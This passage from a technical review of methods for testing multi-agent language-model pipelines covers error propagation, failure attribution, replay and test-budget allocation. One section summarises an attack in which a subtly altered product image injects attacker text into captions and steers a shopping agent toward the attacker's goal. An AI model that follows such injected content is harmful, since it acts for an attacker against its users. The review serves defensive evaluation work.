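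This also affects the path products. Suppose that two connections in a row each halve a change in 80% of cases and triple it in the other 20%. Each has an average of exactly 1. If they amplify independently of each other, the average over the whole path is also 1. If they always amplify on the same questions, it is

0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.

The product of the averages is 1 in both cases. An evaluator should therefore look at the full range of ratios before deciding not to test a connection further, and collect the questions that produced the largest ratios. Those questions will probably be more useful for the next round of tests than a random sample.

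### When a small change sends the system down another route

System P's planner can search again, call a tool or go straight to the answer, so a change in its output may alter which components run next. QUIVER's *bifurcation threshold* for a component is the smallest change in its output that leads to a different route.

Nilayam and Nayak estimated the threshold for the rewriter by swapping its prompt for other versions. They saw no route changes when the rewritten question changed by less than about 0.25. Most of their prompts changed it by 0.70 or more, and they had few cases below 0.4, so the true threshold could be lower. The estimate also depends on how many cases they tried, because it is a minimum and one unusual question can lower it.

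Near the threshold, the planner's output as a whole changed by only about 0.01, but that change switched a category field that determined the route. Multiplying average sensitivities would miss this because, measured by size alone, the planner passed on almost none of the disturbance.

With the swapped prompts, 37.5% of pairs took different routes, compared with 12.9% of ordinary repeats. The increase is hard to interpret because the prompt swaps used 115 questions on which the system was already close to changing its route, while the repeats used 500 ordinary ones. It is more informative to compare changes within the 115 questions. Switching the classifier's label for the type of message changed the route in 36.5% of pairs, about as often as swapping the rewriter's prompt, but it changed the planner's output by about 0.27, compared with 0.01 for the prompt swap. Counting only route changes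 would make the two problems look alike, although the prompt problem requires a less brittle category decision and the label problem requires a planner that relies less on the label.

### Choosing what to test again after a change

A team that edits one component can repeat every component test, which is slow, or test only the edited component and risk missing a problem later in the pipeline. QUIVER offers a rule that falls between these two options.

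1. Run the old and new versions of the component on the same set of questions and measure how much its output changes.
2. Compare this with the *drift budget* of each outgoing connection. The budget is the upstream change beyond which the next component will probably vary more than it does between ordinary repeats.
3. Repeat the tests of the next component if the change exceeds the budget, and skip them if it doesn't.
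4. In systems with loops, also re-test any component in the loop if the change exceeds the threshold for taking another route.

The path products show which components further downstream are candidates for re-testing. If a team re-tests everything with a path sensitivity above 0.5, a change to System P's rewriter requires new tests of the retriever (1.128) but not of the planner (0.333) or the composer (0.356). However, a new rewriter prompt can also make the system take a different route, which the fourth step is meant to catch. That step depends on a threshold that the team can't estimate from logs alone, only by deliberately changing outputs.

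Drift budgets in the experiments ranged from zero, meaning any upstream change called for a re-test, to no limit. A single rule for all connections would therefore waste tests on some and miss problems on others. However, Nilayam and Nayak did not count how many faults a team would miss by following these budgets. They also advise re-measuring the sensitivities after any large change to a prompt, a model or the document index, so the old measurements may not be reliable when a team most needs them.

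### Test inputs that no longer resemble real ones

Nilayam and Nayak call a component test *distribution-faithful* if its inputs have nearly the same distribution as those the component receives in service. In practice, they compared each component's actual outputs with the reference outputs in the test data, field by field.

For System P, the average gap was 0.047 for the message classifier, 0.347 for the planner, 0.646 for the rewriter and 0.696 for the composer. The planner's gaps varied widely by field. They were 0.03 to 0.16 for fields that decide the route and 0.48 to 0.93 for fields that only supply context.

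A large gap may mean that the test data are out of date, that the component is performing badly, or that there are many good ways to write the same answer. The pattern across fields can help to distinguish these causes. After the operators doubled the number of retrieved text fragments without updating their reference data, the gaps were unusually large in three components, but only in fields that refer to fragments. Three components are unlikely to get worse at the same time in just those fields, so the team looked for a shared cause and found the outdated reference data.

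The same gap between test inputs and real ones can badly distort the test score of a component that amplifies differences, but may barely change the score of one that damps them. A team with time to rebuild only one set of test data should therefore consider both the size of the gap and how sensitive the receiving component is to it.

### Predicting system-level errors from each agent's response

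*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger test of whether local measurements predict what happens to the whole system. Its method, REPA, applies to groups of language-model agents that pass messages to one another. The researchers ran each question twice, once normally and once with an inserted error, such as a false date. Another AI model then scored the difference between the two runs at every agent's input and output in four categories: factual errors, invented content, disagreement with the sources, and irrelevance.

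REPA fits two sets of weights for each agent. One describes how the inserted error and the messages from earlier agents combine to change the agent's input. The other describes how a change in the input becomes a change in the output. For example, suppose that an error changes the outputs of two parallel agents by 0.5 and 0.3, and that a third agent's input takes up 0.6 of each. If the third agent passes on 0.8 of the change in its input, the predicted change in its output is

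0.8 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.384.

The real calculation does this for all four categories at once, and an error in one category can cause an error in another. The prediction starts from the measured change at the first affected agent and proceeds through the agents in the order they run. It adds up the contributions of all paths, unlike QUIVER's largest path product.

The two runs in each pair had the same question, language model, prompts and connections between agents, and differed only in the inserted error. Yu and colleagues fitted the weights on one set of questions and left them unchanged for the test questions. They used three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents, including a simple sequence, a debate and a vote. For each combination of arrangement and type of error, they predicted how much the final output would change, then compared the predicted ranking with the measured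 one.

REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.84. Across ten subject areas, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one and ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA's advantage was much smaller in predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. REPA is therefore better suited to choosing what to test in more detail than to estimating how often a system will fail.

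Part of REPA's advantage may come from taking account of where each error entered, whereas the direct regression used one set of weights for errors given to every agent and errors given to just one. False information in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, while the same kind of error given to a single agent lowered it by about 2 to 4. A separate regression for each entry point would have been a fairer comparison. The scoring was also not fully blind, because the AI scorer's input included a description of the inserted error, with an instruction to ignore it as evidence.

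Yu and colleagues also tested whether REPA could identify which agent to repair. They disabled one or two agents in a group, making them return a placeholder instead of doing their work, and then restored the original prompt of at most one agent. To choose it, they measured how much each agent's output had deteriorated compared with a healthy run, subtracted the part attributable to earlier agents, and picked the agent with the largest remainder. The repair raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, almost the 32% of the healthy system. This worked better than restoring a random agent, the last agent, or the one whose output had changed most. Subtracting the deterioration attributable to earlier agents therefore seems worthwhile, although a missing answer is easier to recognise than a subtle mistake.

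In another experiment, only one agent, selected by REPA, received retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 points over no retrieval, while the amount of text processed rose by 16%. This also worked better than giving the documents to the agents at the start of the workflow. Giving them to every agent required considerably more processing and worked better for two of the three language models, but slightly worse for the largest. The experiment shows that helping a single agent can be enough to improve accuracy, but not how much the choice of agent mattered, because it did not test giving the documents to one agent chosen at random.

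### Counting which components deviate when the system fails

REPA needs a description of how the agents are connected and a fitted model of each one. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, use a simpler count. They run the system on an original input and a corrupted copy, and check whether each component behaves consistently. The system fails if at least one component does not. The *failure contribution* of component i is

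FCᵢ = failed runs in which i was inconsistent ÷ all failed runs.

This resembles the Fussell-Vesely measure, and dividing each value by the total over all components turns the values into shares of the blame.

The method was applied to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects in camera images, and five classifiers examine particular kinds of object, such as speed signs. The corruptions included fog, snow and blur. The detector counted as consistent if it found no new objects in the corrupted image, gave the same labels, and placed the boxes around the objects in nearly the same positions. A classifier only had to give the same label. These checks don't require knowing the correct answers, but a component passes them if it makes the same mistake on the original and corrupted images.

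The detector had the highest score for all ten corruptions in the published results. For changes in brightness, it scored 0.50, the speed-sign classifier 0.35 and the main-signal classifier 0.20. For a type of pixel noise, the scores were 0.07, 0.02 and 0.013. Shares of the blame should add up to 1 for each corruption, but these scores do not, so the order of the components is more useful than the numbers.

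Even the order of the scores needs careful interpretation. If the detector misses a speed sign in the corrupted image, the speed-sign classifier never runs, and the method counts this as a deviation by the classifier as well. Some of the classifier's score therefore reflects the detector's errors. The other three classifiers scored zero because the test images never activated them, so their scores are not evidence of reliability. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe the scores as correlations, not causes. The scores can suggest which component to examine first, but finding the cause of a particular failure requires other methods.

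### Attacks that pass through several components

Ordinary variation is also a poor guide to what an attacker could do. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to trace attacks through an agent. It represents the agent as a graph and gives each connection a weight, the highest success rate an attack could reach if all later components followed the information on that connection. The more the weight drops from a component's input to its output, the more robust the component is.

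In one attack on a shopping agent, an almost invisible change to a product photograph caused an image-captioning model to include the attacker's text in 92% of its captions. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks, so the language model that chose its actions had blocked about two thirds of the manipulated captions.

Wu and colleagues then added an evaluator, a component that reviews what the agent has done and can ask for a second attempt. The attack succeeded in 25% of tasks when the evaluator received a clean caption, and in 36% when it received the same manipulated caption as the agent, because it sometimes rejected harmless actions and recommended the attacker's goal. The second rate is five points higher than without an evaluator. That rise is uncertain with only 200 tasks, but a different safeguard showed the same pattern, with rates of 26% and 38%. Testing the evaluator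 only on clean inputs would have made it look like an improvement. The models date from 2024, so the rates are mostly of historical interest.

### Do early or late errors do more damage?

Studies disagree about whether errors at the start or the end of a pipeline are worse, so evaluators need measurements to decide where to test.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, argue for concentrating testing on the start of the pipeline. Their pipeline had four agents, which extracted figures from company reports, calculated changes, wrote a summary and reviewed it. They altered 346 figures after the first stage. An AI judge flagged 72.0% of the false figures at that point, but only 50.9% in the final text. By then, a wrong cost figure might have become a confident sentence about rising costs.

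With automatic checks after each of the first three stages, 16.2% of false figures survived, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end. The first check alone caught 75.4%, and all three together caught 76.9%. The comparison makes early checking look more valuable than it is, because the early checks passed corrections to the next agent, while no agent was left to act on the final check's findings.

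The checks also provide another test of multiplying rates. They missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures respectively. Multiplying these rates predicts that 10.6% would survive, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to figures that changed format, such as through rounding. Independent checks with the same miss rates would together have caught about 89% of the false figures, but these caught 77%, so they must often have missed the same ones.

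Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, reached the opposite conclusion for a single language model solving school mathematics problems step by step. They changed a number in a correct solution and let the model continue. In four-step solutions, an error at step 2 lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, one at step 3 by 29.6 and one at step 4 by 51.7. They suggest that the model often corrects an early mistake but has little chance to correct a late one. However, an appendix to the paper describes drops of about 60% at both step 2 and step 3 for errors of this kind, so the size of the difference is in doubt.

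*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) simulated hardware faults in language models by flipping single bits during a calculation. Faults in the last three or four layers did the most damage, probably because few later layers remained to correct them. In one model, accuracy on a multiple-choice test was between 81.3% and 82.2% for faults in the first 29 layers and about 80.3% for faults in the last three. But faults did more damage when they occurred early in the model's output. On the same test, a fault while the model produced its first word lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 81.8%, and a later fault had almost no effect because the first word was already the answer.

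The findings probably disagree because an error's position matters less than whether later stages can still correct it. The model solving mathematics problems always had the original question, so it could recalculate. In the financial pipeline, each agent received only the previous agent's text, and the reviewer had no access to the company reports.

The studies also measured different things, so both findings can be true of one system. Singh and Pawar inserted all their errors at the same early point and measured how hard the errors became to find. Zhang and colleagues inserted errors at different points and measured how often the final answer was wrong. Even without any checks, about 39% of the false figures in the financial pipeline disappeared before the final report, but an error made by the last agent would have had no later steps in which to disappear. Late errors may therefore be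 more likely to reach the final output, while early errors are easiest to catch soon after they occur.

To find which component's errors most often make a particular system's final answer wrong, an evaluator can insert the same kind of error after each component in turn and count the wrong final answers. Ranking the components by risk would also require knowing how often each one normally makes errors, which none of these experiments measured.

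## Tracing observed failures back to a component

Records of real failures reflect both how often a component makes mistakes and how much damage those mistakes do. The simplest way to use these records is to find the component responsible for each failure, count the failures per component, and start the next round of tests with the component that caused the most.

If a team traces 50 failures of the assistant and blames the output check for 30, the language model for 15 and the retriever for 5, it should look at the check first. Smaller differences may be due to chance. When two components are equally likely to cause a failure, 20 failures will split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time. The team should also divide each count by the number of times the component ran. If two components both fail in 2% of tests, but one had 900 tests and the other 100, the team will record about 18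 failures for the first and 2 for the second. A team that followed the raw counts would then test the first component even more.

Deciding which component caused a failure is hard, especially when several agents pass messages to one another. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) reports that an expert needed about 31 minutes per log, for logs that averaged 33 steps. A thousand such failures would take over 500 hours, so researchers have tried using language models instead.

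A model that sometimes attributes failures to the wrong component can still produce useful counts. Suppose three components caused 600, 300 and 100 failures, and the model is right 70% of the time and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two components. Its counts would be 480, 315 and 205, which overstate the third component's share but keep the ranking. A model that tends to attribute failures to one particular component, such as the last to act, could change the ranking.

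### The Who&When benchmark

The benchmark Who&When, released in May 2025, contains 184 logs of failed attempts by groups of language-model agents at general tasks, such as finding and combining facts from the web. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. In 126 of the logs, a program had assembled the group of agents. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed by hand, and run to as many as 130 steps. The logs from program-assembled groups are mostly much shorter, averaging about nine steps.

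Experts labelled each log with the responsible agent, the step where it went wrong and the reason, and settled disagreements over several rounds. They looked for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They judged this from the log, without rerunning the system.

The benchmark's creators asked language models to find the error in three ways:

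- *All at once:* the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- *Step by step:* the model reads one step at a time and decides after each whether the error has occurred.
- *Binary search:* the model chooses the half of the log that contains the error, then halves that part again until one step remains.

Liao and colleagues give these accuracies for the three methods and for random guessing:

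| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 59.5% | 48.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Step by step | 28.3% | 34.3% | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the short logs, all three methods found the exact step less often than random guessing. Reading the whole log worked much better for finding the agent. Testers need the correct agent to count failures per component, and they can use the exact step to choose which inputs to try next.

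### Accuracy in 2026

*AgenTracer*, an early successor, trained a small model on failures whose causes were known from replaying runs and inserting faults. The model found the exact step that caused the failure in 37.3% of the short logs and 20.7% of the long ones. Three methods from the second half of 2026 do better.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, screen a failed run's log before passing part of it to a language model. Their filter, DuoTrace, learns from successful runs what ordinary steps look like, then keeps only the most unusual 20% of steps in the failed run and the steps directly connected to them. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, traces how an error spreads and looks for agents stuck in a loop, then compares up to four suspected causes.

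*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent used its information correctly. In one example, a program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, and the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. BLADE applies staged refinement to a single log, first estimating which earlier steps each step relied on, then examining only the most likely links. On three sets of failures, it was at least as accurate as a version that examined every link, although it examined only 13% to 23% as many.

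| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoTrace | 72.2% | 72.4% | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| BLADE | 66.7% | 58.6% | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| EMFA | 66.7% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 32.8% |

Across all 184 logs, DuoTrace combined with the existing method CORRECT found the agent responsible for the failure in 72.3% and the exact step in 50.0%. The best of the benchmark's three original methods found the exact step in about 14%. The differences between the 2026 methods are less certain, since scores of 31.0% and 32.8% on the long logs differ by a single log.

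Much of the improvement comes from better language models. When Guo and colleagues just gave a newer model the whole log, it found the step in 50.0% of the short logs and 24.1% of the long ones, and BLADE added only four and seven points. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several 2026 models with plain prompts on part of the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on short logs, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on long logs, at 39.3%. The long-log figure is higher than any long-log result in the table, but it appears to represent only 11 of 28 logs.

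### Inserted failures are easier to trace

A larger benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failures with known causes, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to a certain point and then inserting an error. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple method on the words and character patterns in these logs, and the method found the exact step of the error in 90.9% of the failures it used. When trained and tested on 218 natural failures from another benchmark, the method found the step in only 27.1%. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.3% for its own method on automatically labelled failures, but in *RecordRoute*'s test on the same natural failures, that method reached only 18.8%.

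The trained methods may partly be learning to recognise signs of insertion. RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the inserted errors after Duan and colleagues masked the content words. On agent systems absent from its training data, it found 49.0%, no better than always naming the last step, although it beat that rule when each system counted equally. Guo and colleagues found that many of the benchmark's Magentic-One logs contained a second record of the agents' instructions. In 636 of 811 runs, the inserted step was the only one that differed from this record. They removed the record before testing.

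For natural failures, a short list of suspect steps is more dependable than a single answer. On the 126 short Who&When logs, RecordRoute's first choice was the labelled step 37.5% of the time, and its top three included that step 77.8% of the time. Three random choices would have included it about 35% of the time.

### Running a failure again from one step

A log records what happened, but not what would have happened if one step had gone differently. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests this by keeping everything before a chosen step unchanged, having the same model redo that step, and running the system to the end. Repeating this many times gives the failure rate when that step is redone.

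The results need careful reading because every later step is also new. For example, an agent might look up an order, decide to grant an improper refund, and send the money. In this example, the agent makes that bad decision half the time and nothing else ever goes wrong.

- Resampling the payment leaves the failure rate at 100%, because the decision stands.
- Resampling the decision lowers it to 50%.
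- Resampling the look-up also lowers it to 50%, because the agent then makes the decision again too.

The harmless look-up seems as responsible for the failure as the decision does. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which resampling still lowers the failure rate by more than chance would explain. In this case, that step is the decision.

This rule's results can differ from the labels in Who&When, which mark the earliest decisive error. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all improper refunds but misses this one. Shah's rule assigns the failure to the reviewer, since a fresh review might have stopped the payment, while the benchmark's definition assigns it to the original decision. Both are sensible places to test, but a team should not combine counts made under the two definitions.

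Resampling can also miss consistent mistakes. An agent that always makes the same bad decision will make it again in every rerun, so no step appears to matter. Even if it decides correctly 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance that all 20 of 20 reruns fail. The method is therefore better at finding unlucky decisions than reliably bad components, which often need the most attention.

Blaming a single step is also wrong when two steps jointly cause a failure. In one of Shah's artificial examples, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong about 30% of the time. Starting from a failed run, resampling the later step lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.70. Resampling the earlier step also resamples the later one and lowers the rate to 9%, an effect of 0.91. The two effects add up to 1.61, but resampling both steps lowers the failure rate by only 0.91.

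Shapley values avoid this double counting by averaging a step's contribution over all possible orders of adding the steps. A step is added when it keeps its original action instead of being resampled. The failure rate is 0.09 when both steps are resampled, 0.30 when only one keeps its original action, and 1 when both do. Each step therefore adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it is added first and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 if it is added second, for an average of 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

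Shah checked the method only on small artificial models with known causes. On a real system, the tester needs safe copies of the tools so a rerun does not send a second refund. Rerunning each step of a 30-step log 20 times takes 600 partial runs, and computing Shapley values can take many more. The method therefore suits a few serious failures better than a whole archive.

### Causes outside the agent

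Replay can attribute a failure only to things the tester can change. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulated payment systems in which messages could arrive late or disappear. In one example, the message confirming a payment never arrives, so the agent closes the case and the customer pays for goods that never come. Lost or delayed messages caused the loss in 365 of 545 test cases. One method could change only the agent's actions, so it attributed all 365 losses to the agent, and repairing the actions it identified recovered none of the money.

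In 70 of these cases, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Repairing only one didn't prevent it, so both looked harmless until Sharma repaired them together. The agents were fixed programs rather than language models, and the mix of faults was artificial, so the proportions are weak evidence about real payment systems. The lesson is to include message queues, databases and other infrastructure in the list of components before counting failures.

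The test may also be at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a system that decides whether the agent or a defective task caused a failed software test. Using GPT-5.2 Codex and allowed to run code, AutoTriage had an agreement score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 between human annotators. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task, so a team that discarded those failures would undercount the agent's mistakes.

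### Can language models attribute failures at all?

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models answer poorly because they lack the relevant information or because they fail to use it. For each of seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at the end of each step and estimates whether that step was the error.

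The probes did much better than the models' own answers. With Qwen 7B, the best prompt found the exact step in 14.3% of the short logs and the probe found it in 47.6%. On the long logs, the prompt found it in 7.1% and the probe in 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the error that their answers do not include.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the prompted models, they learned from labelled failures. RecordRoute, which uses no language model, found the step in 37.5% of the short logs after training on labels. The two tests divided the logs differently, but the result suggests that a classifier can learn much of this from the wording alone.

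A further experiment provides better evidence. Zheng and colleagues identified the parts of each model that focused most often on the faulty step and connected them to the parts that most influenced its answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2% on short logs, but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on long ones. The small models therefore seem to have some unused ability, at least on short logs. The study could not examine the internal activity of the leading commercial models, which were already much more accurate without this change.

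### Does a failure have a single cause?

In and colleagues argue that the low scores on Who&When came mainly from its assumption that each failure has one correct explanation. They had three experts independently mark every step they thought contributed to the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1% had a mark from only one expert, 27.8% from two, and 16.2% from all three. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to write a program.

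The researchers then asked language models for several explanations of each failure and scored how closely the combined ranking of steps matched the experts' votes. With 1 as a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. Combining models from different developers worked better than asking one model repeatedly.

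These scores measure something different from the percentages on Who&When, so they do not show that the older benchmark underestimated the models. Some of the disagreement may also be due to mistakes or to the open-ended instructions, which did not define a correct strategy. Step accuracy on Who&When has more than tripled while its labels stayed the same, so ambiguous labels can't be the main reason the first scores were so low, though they may limit how high scores can go.

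When choosing what to test, a team can divide each failure among the suspected components in proportion to the experts' votes, without settling on one cause. If three experts blame the retriever and one of them also blames the language model, the team assigns 0.75 of the failure to the retriever and 0.25 to the language model.

### What failure records leave out

A component with no recorded failures may have had few chances to fail. Earlier faults can also hide later ones. For example, if the assistant's retriever cannot read scanned contracts, the language model never receives their text and so cannot misinterpret it. If a team labels only the earliest decisive error in each run, any later mistakes in that run also go uncounted. The team should therefore expect to see failures recorded in other components after each repair.

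Rare, severe faults are likely to be missing from the record of observed failures. Weighting failures by the damage they caused is better than counting them equally, but it gives no weight to accidents that have not happened. Evaluators have to look for those in other ways, such as fault injection.

Records also omit unnoticed failures. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail without any error message, and that the effects of a bad decision may become visible only many steps later. These omissions can reverse the ranking of components by number of failures. Suppose the output check wrongly blocks 100 good answers and the language model gives 200 subtly wrong ones. If employees report 80% of the blocked answers but only 10% of the wrong ones, the record will contain 80 failures of the output check and 20 of the language model.

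To correct for this, a team can examine a random sample of the runs that seemed to succeed. The reviewer should check each answer against the original documents and not just judge whether it sounds right.

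## Experiments that compare ways of spending a test budget

Failure records can suggest where to test next, but they do not show whether testing there works better than spreading the tests evenly. Researchers can check this by comparing several allocation rules under the same budget. Most run all the tests once, store the results, and then use each rule to select which stored results to look at. This method, called replay, compares every rule on the same data, but it does not estimate performance on future tasks, as Wei-Jung Huang points out in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026).

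Most of these studies divide tests among scenarios, tasks, repeats or whole agents rather than among the components of one system, so they support staged refinement mainly by analogy.

### Searching for harmful failures

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) compares rules for testing an airline customer-service agent that used GPT-4o. The data were 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios, such as cancelling a booking or changing a flight. The agent never failed in 24 of the scenarios.

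Their rule is based on *Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs.

1. Give each scenario a fixed severity score. The score is 5 if the agent should do something irreversible, 4 if it changes a booking and needs a payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if it only looks something up.
2. Start by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each scenario.
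3. Draw a random failure probability for each scenario from its current distribution and multiply it by the severity score.
4. Run the scenario with the highest product.
5. Update that scenario's distribution with the result and return to step 3.

Because the draw is random, the rule may still choose scenarios with few trials, even if they passed them all. After five passes in five trials, a scenario has a 26% chance of drawing a failure probability above 0.2. After 20 passes in 20 trials, the chance is below 1%. A fuller version of the rule also predicts each scenario's failure probability from its description and gives the prediction the weight of two trials, which provides some information about scenarios that have never been run.

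Maji and Ghose Chowdhury added up the severity scores of the failures found with each rule. The table shows each sum as a percentage of the total that a tester who knew every result in advance could have reached.

| Rule | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal testing | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest severity × failure rate so far | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
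| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with predictions | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, 6% of the total, the full rule found 86% of what the perfectly informed tester could have found, and 3.5 times as much as equal testing. But a simpler rule, which multiplied severity by the failure rate so far, reached 82%. Most of the gain at small budgets therefore came from considering severity and following up on failures. Thompson sampling made a clearer difference at 300 trials.

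The measure also counts repeated failures of the same scenario. The published figures imply that the full rule found about 44 failures in 50 trials, compared with 22 for equal testing, and that the failures it found were 1.7 times as severe on average. A team that wanted to find different faults would probably gain less, since it would fix the fault after a scenario failed instead of running that scenario ten more times.

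Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that wrong severity scores could lead the rule to neglect important scenarios. For example, a simple look-up with a score of 1 might sometimes reveal another passenger's data. Its score multiplied by its drawn failure probability can never exceed 1, while the product for a scenario with a score of 5 exceeds 1 whenever its drawn probability is above 20%. With a small budget, the rule might never test the look-up. They also warn that a scenario with few trials should be considered unexamined rather than safe.

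A tester could use the same rule for components by replacing severity with Birnbaum importance, the effect of a component's failure on the whole system. The warning would then apply to the coarse model, because if a missing connection makes the estimate of a component's importance too low, further component tests will not correct that estimate. The rule updates only the failure probabilities.

### Why a search for failures gives the wrong failure rate

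The agent failed in nearly 90% of the 50 trials that the full rule chose, but in just over 40% of all recorded trials. When a tester chooses tests partly because the system is likely to fail them, a plain average of the results is a biased estimate of the overall failure rate.

*Reweighting*, which Innes and Ramamoorthy used for their simulated crashes, corrects this. Suppose that 10% of employees' questions are hard, and the assistant fails on half of these and 5% of the others. Its true failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 9.5%. A tester finds 50 failures in 100 tests on hard questions and 5 in 100 tests on the others. The plain average is 55/200, or 27.5%.

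Hard questions make up 50% of the tests but only 10% of real use, so each hard test should count 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. Each of the other tests should count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times. The corrected rate is

(50 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.8) / 200 = 9.5%.

The aimed sample finds almost three times as many failures as a random sample, which would find about 19. But its estimate of the failure rate is barely more precise, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points compared with 2.1. The most precise split includes only about 40 hard questions and has a standard error of 1.7 points. A team that wants both a list of faults and a failure rate therefore has to compromise or run two samples.

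Every kind of input that causes failures must have some chance of being selected, as in the estimator of Angelopoulos and colleagues. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends mixing some ordinary tests into the aimed sample. If 10% of the tests come from the original distribution, no result can have a weight above ten in the estimate.

Aimed samples are most useful for estimating a rate when failures are very rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a robot control policy that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Ordinary testing would need about 280,000 runs to find 100 failures.

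Adaptive rules can also bias the estimate for a single component. Suppose a component fails half the time, and a tester stops after one test if it passes but runs a second if it fails. The estimated failure rate is 0% in half of all cases and averages 75% in the rest, so its overall average is 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%. A component that passed its first few tests and received no more may therefore fail more often than it did in those tests. A separate random sample, with a size fixed in advance, avoids this problem.

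### Smaller savings when estimating an average

Two studies used a smaller language model to choose questions for testing a larger one. One of them, *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025), tested Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models on text classification. It gave each question its own probability of selection and a matching weight, and reduced the estimation error by 32% on average compared with choosing questions at random.

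That approach did not work for longer answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that individual weights did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. If the small model wrongly rates a question as easy, the tester will rarely select it, and a failure on it will then have a very large weight.

Liu and colleagues instead sorted the questions into five groups by how much the small model's answers varied, and tested more questions in the groups where they expected more varied results. This matched the precision of random sampling while using 15% to 28% fewer graded answers. The estimate is unbiased as long as each group gets at least one test, even if the small model is poor at predicting which groups will have more varied results.

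These savings are much smaller than the speed-ups in finding failures, such as DriveFI's in driving simulations. A random sample already estimates an average fairly efficiently, but it wastes many tests when the aim is to find failures.

### When more tasks stop helping

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked what a tester should add to an evaluation to rank language models more reliably. They analysed almost 30,000 results from nine agent benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. For one benchmark, they define the reliability of a ranking as

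R = M / (M + T/n + S/m + E/(n × m)),

where n is the number of tasks and m the number of scaffolds. M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. T is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, S is the same for particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining variation. A task that is equally hard for every model does not affect the ranking, so it adds nothing to T.

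Adding tasks reduces the terms with T and E but leaves S/m unchanged. For example, let M = 1, T = 2, S = 2 and E = 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, R is 0.48, and even infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.50. Using 25 tasks and four scaffolds takes the same number of runs but raises R to 0.62.

The real benchmarks showed the same pattern. Reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and even infinitely many similar tasks would raise it by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. But reliability for ranking complete systems, each with a fixed model and scaffold, was between 0.935 and 0.994, because the tester then wants to measure differences due to the scaffold as well.

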